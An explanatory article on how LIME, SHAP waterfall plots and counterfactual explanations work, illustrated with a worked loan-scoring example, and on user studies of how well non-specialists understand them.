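# How well non-specialists understand LIME, waterfall plots and counterfactual explanations

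## The three explanations and what each one says

LIME, waterfall plots of Shapley values and counterfactual explanations are three common ways of explaining why a machine learning model gave a particular output. These predictive models take in facts about a case, called features, and return a score, price, probability or category. The features might be income and debt for a lender's model, symptoms for a hospital's model, or the words of a message for a spam filter. For an image, the features in an explanation are usually patches of the picture.

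People can read a model that consists of a few simple rules, but most models in use are too complex for that. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) built a small neural network with 941 adjustable weights to predict law students' first-year grades from three features. A list of those weights would be of no use to a student. The three methods work from how a model's output changes when its inputs change, without examining the model's internals.

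All three also produce local explanations, which cover one output for one case, such as one applicant's refusal or the price of one house, and don't describe how the model behaves in other cases. This limit matters because a feature can be important to a model overall but unimportant in a particular case, or the reverse, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warn in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME.

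Data scientists use these explanations to look for faults in a model. Doctors and loan officers see them beside a recommendation that they can accept or overrule. The decision subject, the person the model's decision is about, may want to understand a refusal, contest it or get a different answer next time. Many of these readers are non-specialists, meaning that they have no training in machine learning, though they may be experts in another field, such as cardiology or law.

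Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, thought that laypeople might be comfortable with a small number of weighted features. Wachter and colleagues doubted that non-experts could interpret simplified local models at all, and proposed counterfactuals partly for that reason. User studies have since tested both expectations, but their results are hard to understand without knowing what each method calculates, which a small example can show.

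### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model has two features, income *I* and debt *D*, both in thousands, and computes

$$\text{score} = 20 + I - 0.05 \times I \times D$$

The lender approves anyone who scores 38 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12 scores 20 + 30 − 18 = 32, so the lender refuses the loan.

The last term of the formula is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. Each extra thousand of income adds a full point for an applicant with no debt, but only 0.4 of a point for an applicant with a debt of 12. The three explanations convey different facts because of this interaction; without it, they would present the same facts in different forms. Trained models contain many interactions.

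### LIME

The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". By January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited the original publication, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method and its many variants. The idea behind it is that a complicated model may curve and jump across its whole range and still look roughly straight close to one case. LIME fits a straight-line model there and reports that instead. It works in four steps:

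1. Make up many cases near the one in question. For the loan, these are imaginary applicants with incomes around 30 and debts around 12. For a text, LIME deletes words at random, and for an image it greys out patches.
2. Run the complex model on every made-up case and record its output.
3. Give each made-up case a weight according to its closeness to the real one, so that near cases count for more.
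4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a search for the simple model *g* that minimises two costs added together:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the complex model, *x* is the case, and *G* is the family of simple models on offer. The first cost, $\mathcal{L}$, measures how badly *g* reproduces *f* in the neighbourhood of *x*. The second, $\Omega$, penalises complexity, and in practice it amounts to a cap on the number of features in the explanation. For linear explanations the first cost is a weighted sum of squared errors:

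$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-d(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Each *z* is a made-up case, and *z′* is the same case in a form people can read, such as a list of which words are present. The closeness weight $\pi_x$ falls as the distance *d* grows, and the width $\sigma$ controls how fast.

LIME is a feature attribution, a local explanation that gives each feature a number for its part in the output. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes LIME's number as a rate of change, which is how much the output changes when the feature changes a little. With made-up applicants spread evenly around the real one, LIME's slopes for the loan are +0.4 points per thousand of income and −1.5 points per thousand of debt. The interaction drops out of the fit because, with an even spread,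 it pushes as many made-up applicants above the straight line as below it. LIME's numbers are usually displayed as a bar chart, with positive bars on one side and negative bars on the other.

The standard software departs from this textbook version. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the default program for data in tables. It first cuts each feature into ranges that hold roughly equal shares of the data, then gives a weight to the case being in its range. Our applicant would see a bar labelled with something like "debt between 10 and 15", which compares that range with the others but does not show a rate per thousand. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the complex model is linear, the weights are proportional to its true coefficients. But for models that split the data into boxes, as decision trees do, they found artefacts that can mislead.

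The neighbourhood is a bigger difficulty. In the textbook chapter *LIME*, Christoph Molnar points out that, for tables, the program draws its made-up cases from around the centre of the training data and relies on the closeness weights to make the fit local to the case being explained. The default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and Molnar can find no justification for it. The width matters even in the loan example. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 8, and the width is so large that closeness hardly counts. The slopes then become +0.6 and −2.0, which describe the surroundings of the average applicant instead of the refused one.

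With less orderly models, the sign can change too. Wachter and colleagues drew straight-line approximations to a wavy curve at the same point, varying only the range each line had to cover. Some lines rose and others fell. LIME's made-up cases are also random, so two runs on the same applicant can return different weights, an instability that Knab and colleagues list among the method's known faults. A researcher who shows participants a LIME chart is therefore showing them one of several that the method could have produced.

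### Shapley values and the waterfall plot

SHAP also gives each feature a number, but calculates it differently. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to share a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies his method by treating the features as the players and the difference between the model's actual output and a baseline output as the payoff. The baseline is usually the model's average prediction.

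The calculation requires the model's output when only some of the features are known, but most models cannot run with missing values. SHAP fills the gaps with background values, which usually come from a single average case or a set of typical ones, according to *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021). For the loan, suppose the background is a single case with an income of 40 and a debt of 8. The model gives this case a score of 44, which is the baseline. The refused applicant scores 12 points lower, and SHAP divides those 12 points between income and debt.

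The contribution of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have background values. The square bracket holds the change that feature *i* makes when it joins the group. The fraction in front looks forbidding, but it is only the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The lecture slides *Shapley Values for Local Explanations* give the formula in that second form, which is the easier one to work by hand: go through every order of the features, switch them one at a time from the background value to the applicant's value, and average the changes.

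Two features can be considered in two orders. If income goes first, the score drops from 44 to 38, and debt then takes it from 38 to 32, so each feature accounts for 6 points. If debt goes first, the score drops from 44 to 36, so debt accounts for 8 points and income for the remaining 4. The averages are −5 for income and −7 for debt. The order matters because the two features interact, and averaging avoids favouring either order.

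The baseline and the contributions add up to the output: 44 − 5 − 7 = 32. This property is called additivity, or local accuracy in Lundberg and Lee's terms, and LIME's usual settings do not guarantee it. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this form that satisfy additivity and two other conditions. The first is that an absent feature must receive zero. The second is that a feature's number must not fall if a change to the model makes that feature count for at least as much as before in every combination. However, the proof applies to exact Shapley values, and the number of calculations needed to find them doubles with every extra feature. Amparore and colleagues report that the general-purpose version of the software switches to an approximation once a case has more than 11 features.

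A SHAP *waterfall plot* shows how the features' contributions add to the baseline to give the model's output. According to the developers' guide, the chart starts at the bottom with the baseline, and each row above it shows one feature's contribution as a horizontal bar, red if it raises the output and blue if it lowers it. Each bar starts where the one below it ended, so the top bar ends at the model's output. According to the SHAP reference page, the program sorts the rows by size and merges the smallest contributions into one row at the bottom if the chart would otherwise exceed its limit, ten rows by default. The loan chart has only two rows. The lower bar, for "income = 30", runs from 44 down to 39, and the upper bar, for "debt = 12", runs from 39 down to 32.

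The 39 in this chart is a by-product of averaging, and the model did not produce it at any stage of the calculation. The model gives an applicant with an income of 30 and the baseline debt of 8 a score of 38. The rows appear in order of size because the plotting program sorts them. It is easy to misread the chart as a sequence in which the applicant began with 44 points, had 39 after the model processed income, and ended on 32.

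The horizontal axis can also confuse readers. The guide's example model predicts whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and for that type of model SHAP shows log-odds by default instead of probabilities. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50 percent, −1 to about 27 percent and −2 to about 12 percent. A bar from 0 to −1 therefore represents a drop of about 23 percentage points, while an equally long bar from −1 to −2 represents a drop of about 15.

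Two other charts show the same contributions. An ordinary bar chart draws every bar from a common zero line and doesn't show the sum. A force plot arranges the contributions along a single line, with the upward and downward ones meeting at the output.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states changes to the input that would have changed the output. It gives no numbers for the features' shares. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that a counterfactual is usually defined as the "closest" alternative input that gets a different outcome, and that the great majority of work has considered only one type of counterfactual.

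Under the formula, the refused applicant's score reaches 38 if debt falls to 8 and income stays at 30, or if income rises to 45 and debt stays at 12. Changing both also works, as an income of 36 with a debt of 10 scores exactly 38. These are point-based counterfactuals, which give exact target values. A region-based counterfactual gives a range instead, such as "a debt of 8 or less".

For a real model a computer has to search. Wachter and colleagues set the search up as

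$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

where *x′* is the altered input and *y′* the output it should reach. The first term punishes a candidate for missing the target, and the program raises $\lambda$ step by step until the miss is small enough. The second term is the distance from the real case, which keeps the changes small.

Everything then depends on how the program measures distance, because a thousand of income and a thousand of debt need not be equally large steps. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, its typical distance from the median among the people in the data, and adding up the results:

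$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Suppose the deviation is 12 for income and 5 for debt. Cutting debt by 4 is then a distance of 4/5 = 0.8 and raising income by 15 is a distance of 15/12 = 1.25, so a debt of 8 is the nearest counterfactual. If debts in the data varied less, with a deviation of 2, the debt cut would be a distance of 4/2 = 2, and an income of 45 would be the nearest. The advice changes because other people's debts are different, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

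Wachter and colleagues ran into problems when they tried the search on their law-school network. With plain squared distance, it proposed grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. After they switched to the measure above, it left grade averages alone and changed the entrance exam score. For the two students in their table recorded as black, it also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. They add that the absence of such a change would not have proved that the predictions were independent of race, since a counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which a decision depends. Similarly, "a debt of 8" is not evidence that income played no part in the refusal.

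For this reason among others, they recommend giving people several different counterfactuals instead of only the nearest.

### Where the outputs stop

The three results for the loan look as if one could be converted into another. LIME has slopes of +0.4 and −1.5, the waterfall plot has bars of −5 and −7, and the counterfactuals are a debt of 8 or an income of 45. The table compares the model's real scores after various changes with the scores a reader would expect from the slopes, or from assuming that a bar disappears once its feature returns to its value in the baseline case.

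| Change from income 30, debt 12 | Actual score | Expected from LIME's slopes | Expected from removing the bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to 40 | 36 | 36 | 37 |
| Debt falls to 8 | 38 | 38 | 39 |
| Income rises to 40 and debt falls to 8 | 44 | 42 | 44 |
| Income rises to 36 and debt falls to 10 | 38 | 37.4 | no figure |
| Debt falls to 8 but income slips to 28 | 36.8 | 37.2 | no figure |

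The bars add up to the correct change in score only when every feature moves to the baseline case at once. Raising income to 40 alone gains 4 points, although its bar shows 5, and cutting debt to 8 alone gains 6, although its bar shows 7. Doing both gains 12, because the combination adds two more points, which the Shapley calculation splits equally between the two features. Someone who expects 5 points from a higher income alone is therefore concluding something the chart does not support. This error is called over-interpretation, and experiments have recorded it often.

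A contribution can even mislead readers about which change would help. Another applicant to the same lender, with an income of 30 and a debt of 24, scores 14, and income's Shapley contribution is −2. Raising this applicant's income to 40 would lower the score to 12, although the negative contribution seems to imply that more income would help. The cause is a peculiarity of the formula, in which every extra thousand of income lowers the score when debt is above 20, but trained models have peculiarities too. In the example from SHAP's guide, a capital gain of 2,174 dollars sharply reduces a person's predicted chance of being a high earner, and the guide notes that a waterfall plot cannot show what would happen if the gain were different.

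Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalized this point in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers any attribution method that, like SHAP, has additivity and treats a feature on its own when the model contains no interactions. If the model can be moderately complex, no way of reading such attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at whether raising a feature will raise the output, because many pairs of models share the same attributions but respond to the change in opposite ways. The result describes the worst case and does not apply to linear models. Their simple remedy is to run the model with the value in question, such as an income of 40, and see what it outputs.

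LIME's slopes do better in the first two rows of the table because this formula is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed. They fail when both features change. At an income of 36 and a debt of 10, the slopes predict a near miss, but the model approves the loan. LIME's and SHAP's numbers are also not interchangeable. Amparore and colleagues convert a Shapley contribution into a slope by dividing it by the feature's distance from its background value. Here, that gives +0.5 per thousand of income and −1.75 per thousand of debt, halfway between LIME's slopes at the applicant and the slopes at the baseline case. LIME measures importance over small changes near the case, while SHAP measures it over the whole distance from the background, and Amparore and colleagues conclude that the two are not directly comparable. Neither set of numbers includes the pass mark of 38, so a decision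 subject who has only the slopes or only the bars cannot work out what would have been enough for approval.

Counterfactuals do supply that, but the definition given by Wachter and colleagues has an easily missed condition that all other variables stay constant, and in life they often do not. Suppose the applicant clears 4 thousand of debt by selling a van that brought in 2 thousand a year from weekend deliveries. Debt is now 8, as advised, but income has fallen to 28, the score is 36.8 and the lender refuses again. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe someone who changes jobs for a better salary and so resets another feature, length of employment, to zero. They add that the advice assumes a stable model. If the lender retrains it or moves the pass mark to 40 while the applicant is saving up, a debt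 of 8 is no longer enough.

The three explanations serve different purposes, so none of this settles which is best. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that Shapley values are a poor fit for what people want from an explanation. That seems fair if people want advice. Barocas and colleagues, however, separate advice from justification, and hold that a person may deserve to know which factors dominated a decision whether or not they can change them. They compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that American lenders must give for a refusal, and observe that someone told only the easiest route to approval may never learn what else counted heavily against them. A full set of contributions at least accounts for the whole gap, even if the way it divides the gap is open to argument.

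### How studies measure understanding

Researchers who test these explanations on people mostly use four kinds of measure. Quizzes and forward simulation measure objective comprehension, which is how well people answer questions that have right answers. Self-ratings measure subjective comprehension, which is how well people say they understand. Decision tasks record what people do when they can see the explanation.

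A quiz has questions about the explanation itself. Collaris and colleagues recruited participants through the online panel Prolific, showed them charts explaining predicted house prices, and set multiple-choice questions on the size of each feature's impact, its direction, and how the contributions add up. Correct answers show that a reader can read the information from the chart, but they are weaker evidence that the reader knows what it is useful for. For example, a quiz on the loan chart might ask what the score would be without the debt bar. The correct answer from the chart's arithmetic is 39, and a participant could give it even if they believed that the model would also give 39 to an applicant with the baseline debt, when it actually gives 38.

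In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new case. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used it with 127 volunteers and a simulated app that judged whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. In a training phase, the volunteers guessed the app's verdict on one person after another, and got feedback and an explanation each time. They then judged new people without help, and their accuracy in this second phase measured what they had learned. Forward simulation is a harder test than a quiz because it requires some working idea of how the system behaves. It also needs a comparison group that sees no explanations, because most adults already know that more drinks make a person more likely to be over the limit, and could do reasonably well on that alone.

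Forward simulation has another problem with local explanations, which are accurate only near one case. Suppose a participant has studied LIME's slopes for the refused applicant and must predict the outcome for someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 16. Applying the slopes correctly gives 32 + 12 − 6 = 38, an approval, but the model gives 32, a refusal. The participant gets the question wrong despite using the explanation correctly, so a low test score may reflect the explanation's limited range as much as the participant's misunderstanding of it.

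Self-ratings are easy to collect, and questionnaires often combine them with ratings of satisfaction and trust. They show whether people like an explanation, which affects whether anyone will use it, but they are poor evidence of understanding. Warren and colleagues cite psychological research in which people overestimate how well they understand complex mechanisms. They also describe an earlier study of a simulated app for insulin doses. Participants who saw contrasting rules as explanations rated their own understanding higher than participants who saw no explanation did. However, they were no better at predicting what the app would advise, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

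Decision tasks come closest to testing what explanations are for. Participants might see the model's advice and decide whether to grant a loan, or choose which change an applicant should make. Success shows that the explanation was useful in that setting, but participants can succeed without understanding it well. A doctor may use medical knowledge to reject a bad recommendation after barely glancing at the chart, and people who simply follow the model will score well if it is nearly always right. To separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice, a study needs one group that sees only the model's output, another that sees the output with the explanation, and some cases in which the model is wrong.

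## Experiments on LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in a 2016 paper that also reported three experiments on whether its explanations help people notice a bad model. Researchers later gave people the harder task of predicting what a model will do, and the results were much weaker.

### Noticing a bad model

The first experiment used two models that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". One was trained on the raw messages and relied on accidental patterns in them. For instance, the word "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those came from the atheism group. The other model was trained on messages with many such words removed. On unseen messages from the same groups, the raw model was right 94.0 percent of the time and the cleaned model 88.6 percent. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, which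 represented real-world data, the raw model was right 57.3 percent of the time and the cleaned model 69.0 percent.

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers knew the basics of religion and were not machine learning experts. Each looked at six documents, with up to six important words marked for each model, and judged which of two models would do better in the real world. The task had four versions, with 100 people in each. The marked words came either from LIME or from a cruder method that deletes words until the prediction flips. The documents were chosen either at random or by a routine that selects a varied set covering the most important words.

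People chose well in all four versions. They did better with LIME than with the cruder method, and much better with the varied documents than with random ones. But no group saw only the documents and the models' predictions, without an explanation, so the results show how the explanations compared but not how much any of them helped.

In the second experiment, workers repaired the worse model. Ten people each looked at ten documents with ten marked words apiece and crossed out those they thought the model should ignore. The researchers retrained the model once for each person, showed each new version to five more workers, and repeated the process, producing 250 models after three rounds. Each model took just under 11 minutes of human work. With the varied documents, workers removed about 200 words per model, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those. Accuracy on the web pages rose,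 although the workers did not know those pages existed.

People with no training in machine learning can therefore use a LIME explanation to apply something they already know, but neither task required them to understand LIME's numbers. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, whatever the length of its bar. The paper also included a test that depended on the weights, but it used simulated readers instead of the workers. A program subtracted the weights of suspect words and checked whether LIME's simple model would still give the same answer.

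The third experiment is the best known. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model learned to detect snow. Participants saw ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. They said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed only the patches that had most influenced each prediction.

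| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, so the result does not carry over to non-specialists. Ribeiro and colleagues chose them because the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data by accident. The students judged only a flawed model, which they were right to distrust, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations made them more discerning or just more suspicious. Nearly half had already thought of snow before they saw LIME's explanations, though they had other theories too.

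### Predicting what the model will do

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The researchers required this background because the explanations involve probabilities and approximations, which suggests that they expected other readers to struggle.

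One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The LIME explanations listed five features with their weights, along with the starting value, the total and the model's predicted output.

In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some complained that what they had learned was hard to remember. Hase and Bansal also ran a test they call counterfactual simulation, in which participants saw a case and the model's output for it, then predicted the output after a program had edited the case. The name does not refer to counterfactual explanations.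 Participants made these predictions first without an explanation of the original case and then with one.

The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who judged film reviews perfectly but knew nothing about the model would therefore get only 50 percent in the forward test. Similarly, the edits had an even chance of changing the model's output.

| Responses | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME, in points | 95 percent margin |
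|---|---|---|---|
| Census data, both tests | 70.7 | +11.25 | ± 8.83 |
| Film reviews, both tests | 62.7 | +0.99 | ± 9.58 |
| Forward simulation, both kinds of data | 69.7 | +5.70 | ± 9.05 |
| Counterfactual simulation, both kinds of data | 63.1 | +5.25 | ± 10.59 |

The first two rows and the last two divide the same responses in different ways, so they overlap. Only the gain on census data is statistically significant. It is large, about one extra correct answer in nine, and none of the other four methods produced a similar gain on either kind of data. LIME made no detectable difference for film reviews, but the margin of error is nearly ten points, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

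The census result is tentative because the study had 39 completed tests for ten combinations of method and data, or about four people per combination. Participants also answered the same questions twice, and every group saw explanations in between. Practice alone probably didn't produce the gain, since people who saw other explanations had the same practice and improved by only about 0 to 5 points. But one of those groups saw LIME's explanation together with three others, and its accuracy on census data rose by just 0.33 points. Either the extra explanations obscured what was useful in LIME's, or some of the 11-point gain was luck.

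Counterfactual simulation should suit LIME better than forward simulation does, because the new case is an edited version of the one LIME explained, but in this study the gains were about the same for both. One item shows why that similarity may not be enough. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated it negative after "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". LIME had listed five words for the original review, including the three that changed, but each had a weight below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91. A participant who read those numbers correctly would have expected the rating to stay positive. Only 7 of the 13 people who saw some type of explanation got this item right.

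Participants still rated LIME the highest of the five methods for both reviews and census records. When asked on a scale of 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the system had reached its answer, they gave LIME an average of 4.78 for reviews and 5.36 for census records. Across all the methods, Hase and Bansal found no sign that people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to answer correctly about it. For census data, they estimated that one extra rating point changed accuracy by somewhere between a loss of 2.6 percentage points and a gain of 5.3. These results don't rule out a small connection, but they make ratings a poor substitute for testing whether people understand an explanation.

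### LIME and SHAP with the feature names hidden

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME with SHAP. Its 46 participants were scientists and practitioners with experience in machine learning or data science rather than non-specialists, but 34 of them had never worked with explanation methods of this kind. The study assigned 24 participants to LIME and 22 to SHAP.

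The model sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices using five features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. In a trial run, people had read their own ideas about crime into the charts instead of looking at what the charts showed, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. This tests chart reading more cleanly, but it also keeps people from using their knowledge of what the features mean, which the workers in the 2016 experiments had used well.

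In the first assignment, participants studied explanations for three homes that the model had classified as low-price, then answered questions about two more low-price homes, such as which features mattered most and whether a given value of F1 made "low price" more likely. They earned 2 points for a correct answer, lost 1 for a wrong one and scored 0 for "I do not know". The average score was 11.42 with LIME and 13.73 with SHAP, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

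SHAP users outscored LIME users only on the first home, the easy case, where the model was confident in its prediction. The model was much less confident about the second home, which was close to the boundary with another price class. SHAP users averaged 8.18 points on the first home and 5.55 on the second, while LIME users' average barely changed, from 5.42 to 6.0. On the first home, LIME users often answered "I do not know" to a question about F3.

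Partway through the study, Jalali and colleagues began asking people which home had been harder. Of the 20 who answered, 15 said the first, and one of them explained that by the second home it was clear how to use the charts. None of those 15 had answered the questions about the second home correctly, which presumably means that none got every question right, since average scores on that home were well above zero. They had become more comfortable with the charts without mastering them.

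Among LIME users, those with high confidence had the lowest median score on the first assignment, at 10, compared with 11 for those with low confidence and 14 for those in between. More experienced LIME users also scored lower than less experienced ones, apparently because they hurried, since people who took longer did better. Among SHAP users, both confidence and experience were associated with higher scores.

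### What extra examples added

In the second assignment, participants saw one explained home from each price class and had to predict the model's output for two new homes, both of which the model had misclassified. LIME users predicted its output correctly in 20 of 48 answers (42 percent) and SHAP users in 15 of 44 (34 percent). Blind guessing among the three classes would be correct about 33 percent of the time. Of the 22 SHAP users, 15 had learned enough about homes to work out the home's true price class, but not enough about the model to predict its mistake.

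Jalali and colleagues then added examples that the model had misclassified, along with what they call counterfactual samples. The added homes were all close to the boundary between classes. They came with their own charts, rather than with statements such as "with one more room, this home would have been in the high-price class". The result therefore concerns LIME and SHAP with better-chosen examples, and is weak evidence about counterfactual explanations.

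Participants improved with the extra examples. LIME users predicted the model's output correctly in 31 of 48 answers (65 percent) and SHAP users in 23 of 44 (52 percent). The number of participants who gave both the true class and the model's wrong one rose from 4 to 15 among LIME users and from 7 to 12 among SHAP users. On the overall assignment score, LIME users improved clearly and ended significantly ahead of SHAP users. The SHAP users' improvement was borderline, and was significant only in an analysis that adjusted for differences between individuals.

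Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the third assignment used the same two homes and questions as the second, and no group repeated it without the new material. The new examples could also have helped people who ignored the explanations. One LIME user said they always compared the plain bar chart of a home's features with the labelled examples, which is a sensible way to guess a price class but doesn't use LIME. A group that saw the extra homes with labels but no explanations would have separated the effect of the examples from that of the explanations.

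### Where the charts confused people

The complaints in the interviews can be traced to how the software works. LIME users did not understand why the value ranges changed between similar homes. For one low-price home the chart might show "F1 between 0.26 and 0.36", and for another "F1 below 0.26". The standard program reports the range that a case falls into, so two homes on either side of 0.26 get different labels. To a reader who doesn't know this, the model seems to have changed its rule. Another participant was confused because the same range appeared for homes in different classes, and understood only after the researchers explained it. Knab and colleagues point out that LIME's instability between runs creates a similar doubt, because a reader cannot tell whether the change comes from the model or from LIME.

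Another complaint was that LIME's charts do not show how a feature affects the other classes. A chart for "low price" may show that a feature makes this class less likely, but not whether "medium" or "high" becomes more likely as a result. SHAP's charts did show this, but they had more bars, and one user called the search through all the bars and numbers "very demanding and tiring". LIME's ranges had the advantage of giving people a threshold to apply to a new home, while SHAP users had trouble working out where a feature's value stopped helping and started hurting.

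The SHAP charts also changed scale from one home to the next. The software stretched the bars to fill the space, so they were long even when every feature contributed almost nothing. People compared bar lengths across charts and concluded that a feature mattered more for one home than another when its contribution was actually smaller. Eight SHAP users said the charts had confused them, and all eight complained about the scaling. Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales, which would be easy to provide.

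About three-quarters of participants said the explanations in the second assignment had not given them enough information to judge a new home. They were largely right, since the assignment asked them to generalise from three local explanations.

### Easy to read, easy to misread

A small pilot in 2025 compared LIME with a variant that fits a decision tree instead of a linear model. Six of the eight participants had a background in machine learning. They saw pictures containing several objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, and said whether the presence of one object raised, lowered or did not affect the model's confidence that another was there. All eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use and the tree difficult or very difficult, yet they answered 25 percent more questions correctly with the tree. With either method, their answers had little in common with the guesses they had made beforehand,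 so they were not simply relying on intuition. They probably misread LIME without noticing. A study of eight people is weak evidence, but its results agree with those of the larger studies.

Some reports from readers are much more favourable. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021) used LIME and SHAP to explain forecasts of the deals that a Finnish consultancy would close, based on its earlier sales activities. They concluded that both methods had greatly helped lay people understand the predictions. The company had previously relied on hunches about what drove its sales, so almost any explanation of the forecasts would have been new information.

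With medical images, the readers know far more about the subject than about the model. Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, surveyed 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists. Eighteen had more than ten years of medical experience, but 16 had never used an AI imaging tool and only four had heard of explanation tools for such images. They looked at X-rays from a pneumonia model and CT scans from a COVID-19 model. LIME covered the less important areas of each image with a grey mask. The alternative, Grad-CAM, laid a coloured heatmap over the whole image, using information from inside the neural network.

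The clinicians rated Grad-CAM and LIME on scales of 1 to 5. They preferred Grad-CAM for coherence and trust, but had doubts about using it in practice. The survey covered how useful, accurate, clear and trustworthy the explanations seemed to the clinicians, who did not have to predict the model's output or find its errors.

One criterion was whether an explanation truthfully reflects how the model reached its decision, which a clinician cannot judge by looking at a scan. A mask that leaves a patch of healthy tissue visible may be a bad explanation of a good model, or an accurate explanation of a model that has learned the wrong thing, as the wolf detector did when it learned to rely on snow. A low rating would be reasonable only in the first case, because in the second the mask correctly shows what the model used.

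## Experiments on waterfall plots and other contribution charts

SHAP's software can show the same contributions in a plain bar chart, a waterfall plot or a force plot. The waterfall and force plots show how the contributions add up, but they give the reader more to take in. In April 2026, Collaris and colleagues published two experiments on the three charts. They knew of no earlier formal test with lay readers, although all three charts are common in research papers and in practice. They expected the waterfall and force plots to work better than bar charts, especially for people with good visual skills or some experience of AI.

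### Nine questions about a house price

All participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers did not screen them for knowledge of AI, but asked them to rate their own. After attention checks, 546 people remained, 267 in the first experiment and 279 in the second.

The model predicted house prices in Boston from 12 features, such as the crime rate, the tax rate and the number of rooms. Each participant saw one type of chart for one house, answered nine questions and rated the chart, then did the same with a second type of chart for another house. The order varied, so the researchers could separately analyse how people did with each chart when they saw it first and when they saw it second.

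| Group | What the questions asked |
|---|---|
| Importance (2 questions) | Which feature contributes most to the price; which is among the three most or least important |
| Direction (4 questions) | Which features have a positive or negative impact; which is the first, second or third largest positive or negative contributor; which features would raise the price if the model did not consider them; what happens to the price if a feature's value increases |
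| Additivity (3 questions) | The combined effect of two features; a minimal set of features that puts the price above a given amount; a combination of features, from a choice of four, that does the same |

Some of these questions, such as the one about features the model did not use, have a right answer only if one accepts the chart's arithmetic. The model may behave differently from what the chart implies, as the loan example showed.

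### What the waterfall plot added

Participants did well on the importance questions and much worse on the rest. The researchers estimated by regression that a typical participant with a bar chart had about an 87 percent chance of getting an importance question right, compared with 44 percent for a direction question and 49 percent for an additivity question. One unusual direction question and one unusual additivity question lower the last two figures.

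Among people seeing their first chart, the waterfall plot did no better than the bar chart in any group, even on additivity. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the effort of reading the extra information cancelled out its benefit. Another possibility is that people did not need it, since they can find the combined effect of two features by adding two bars.

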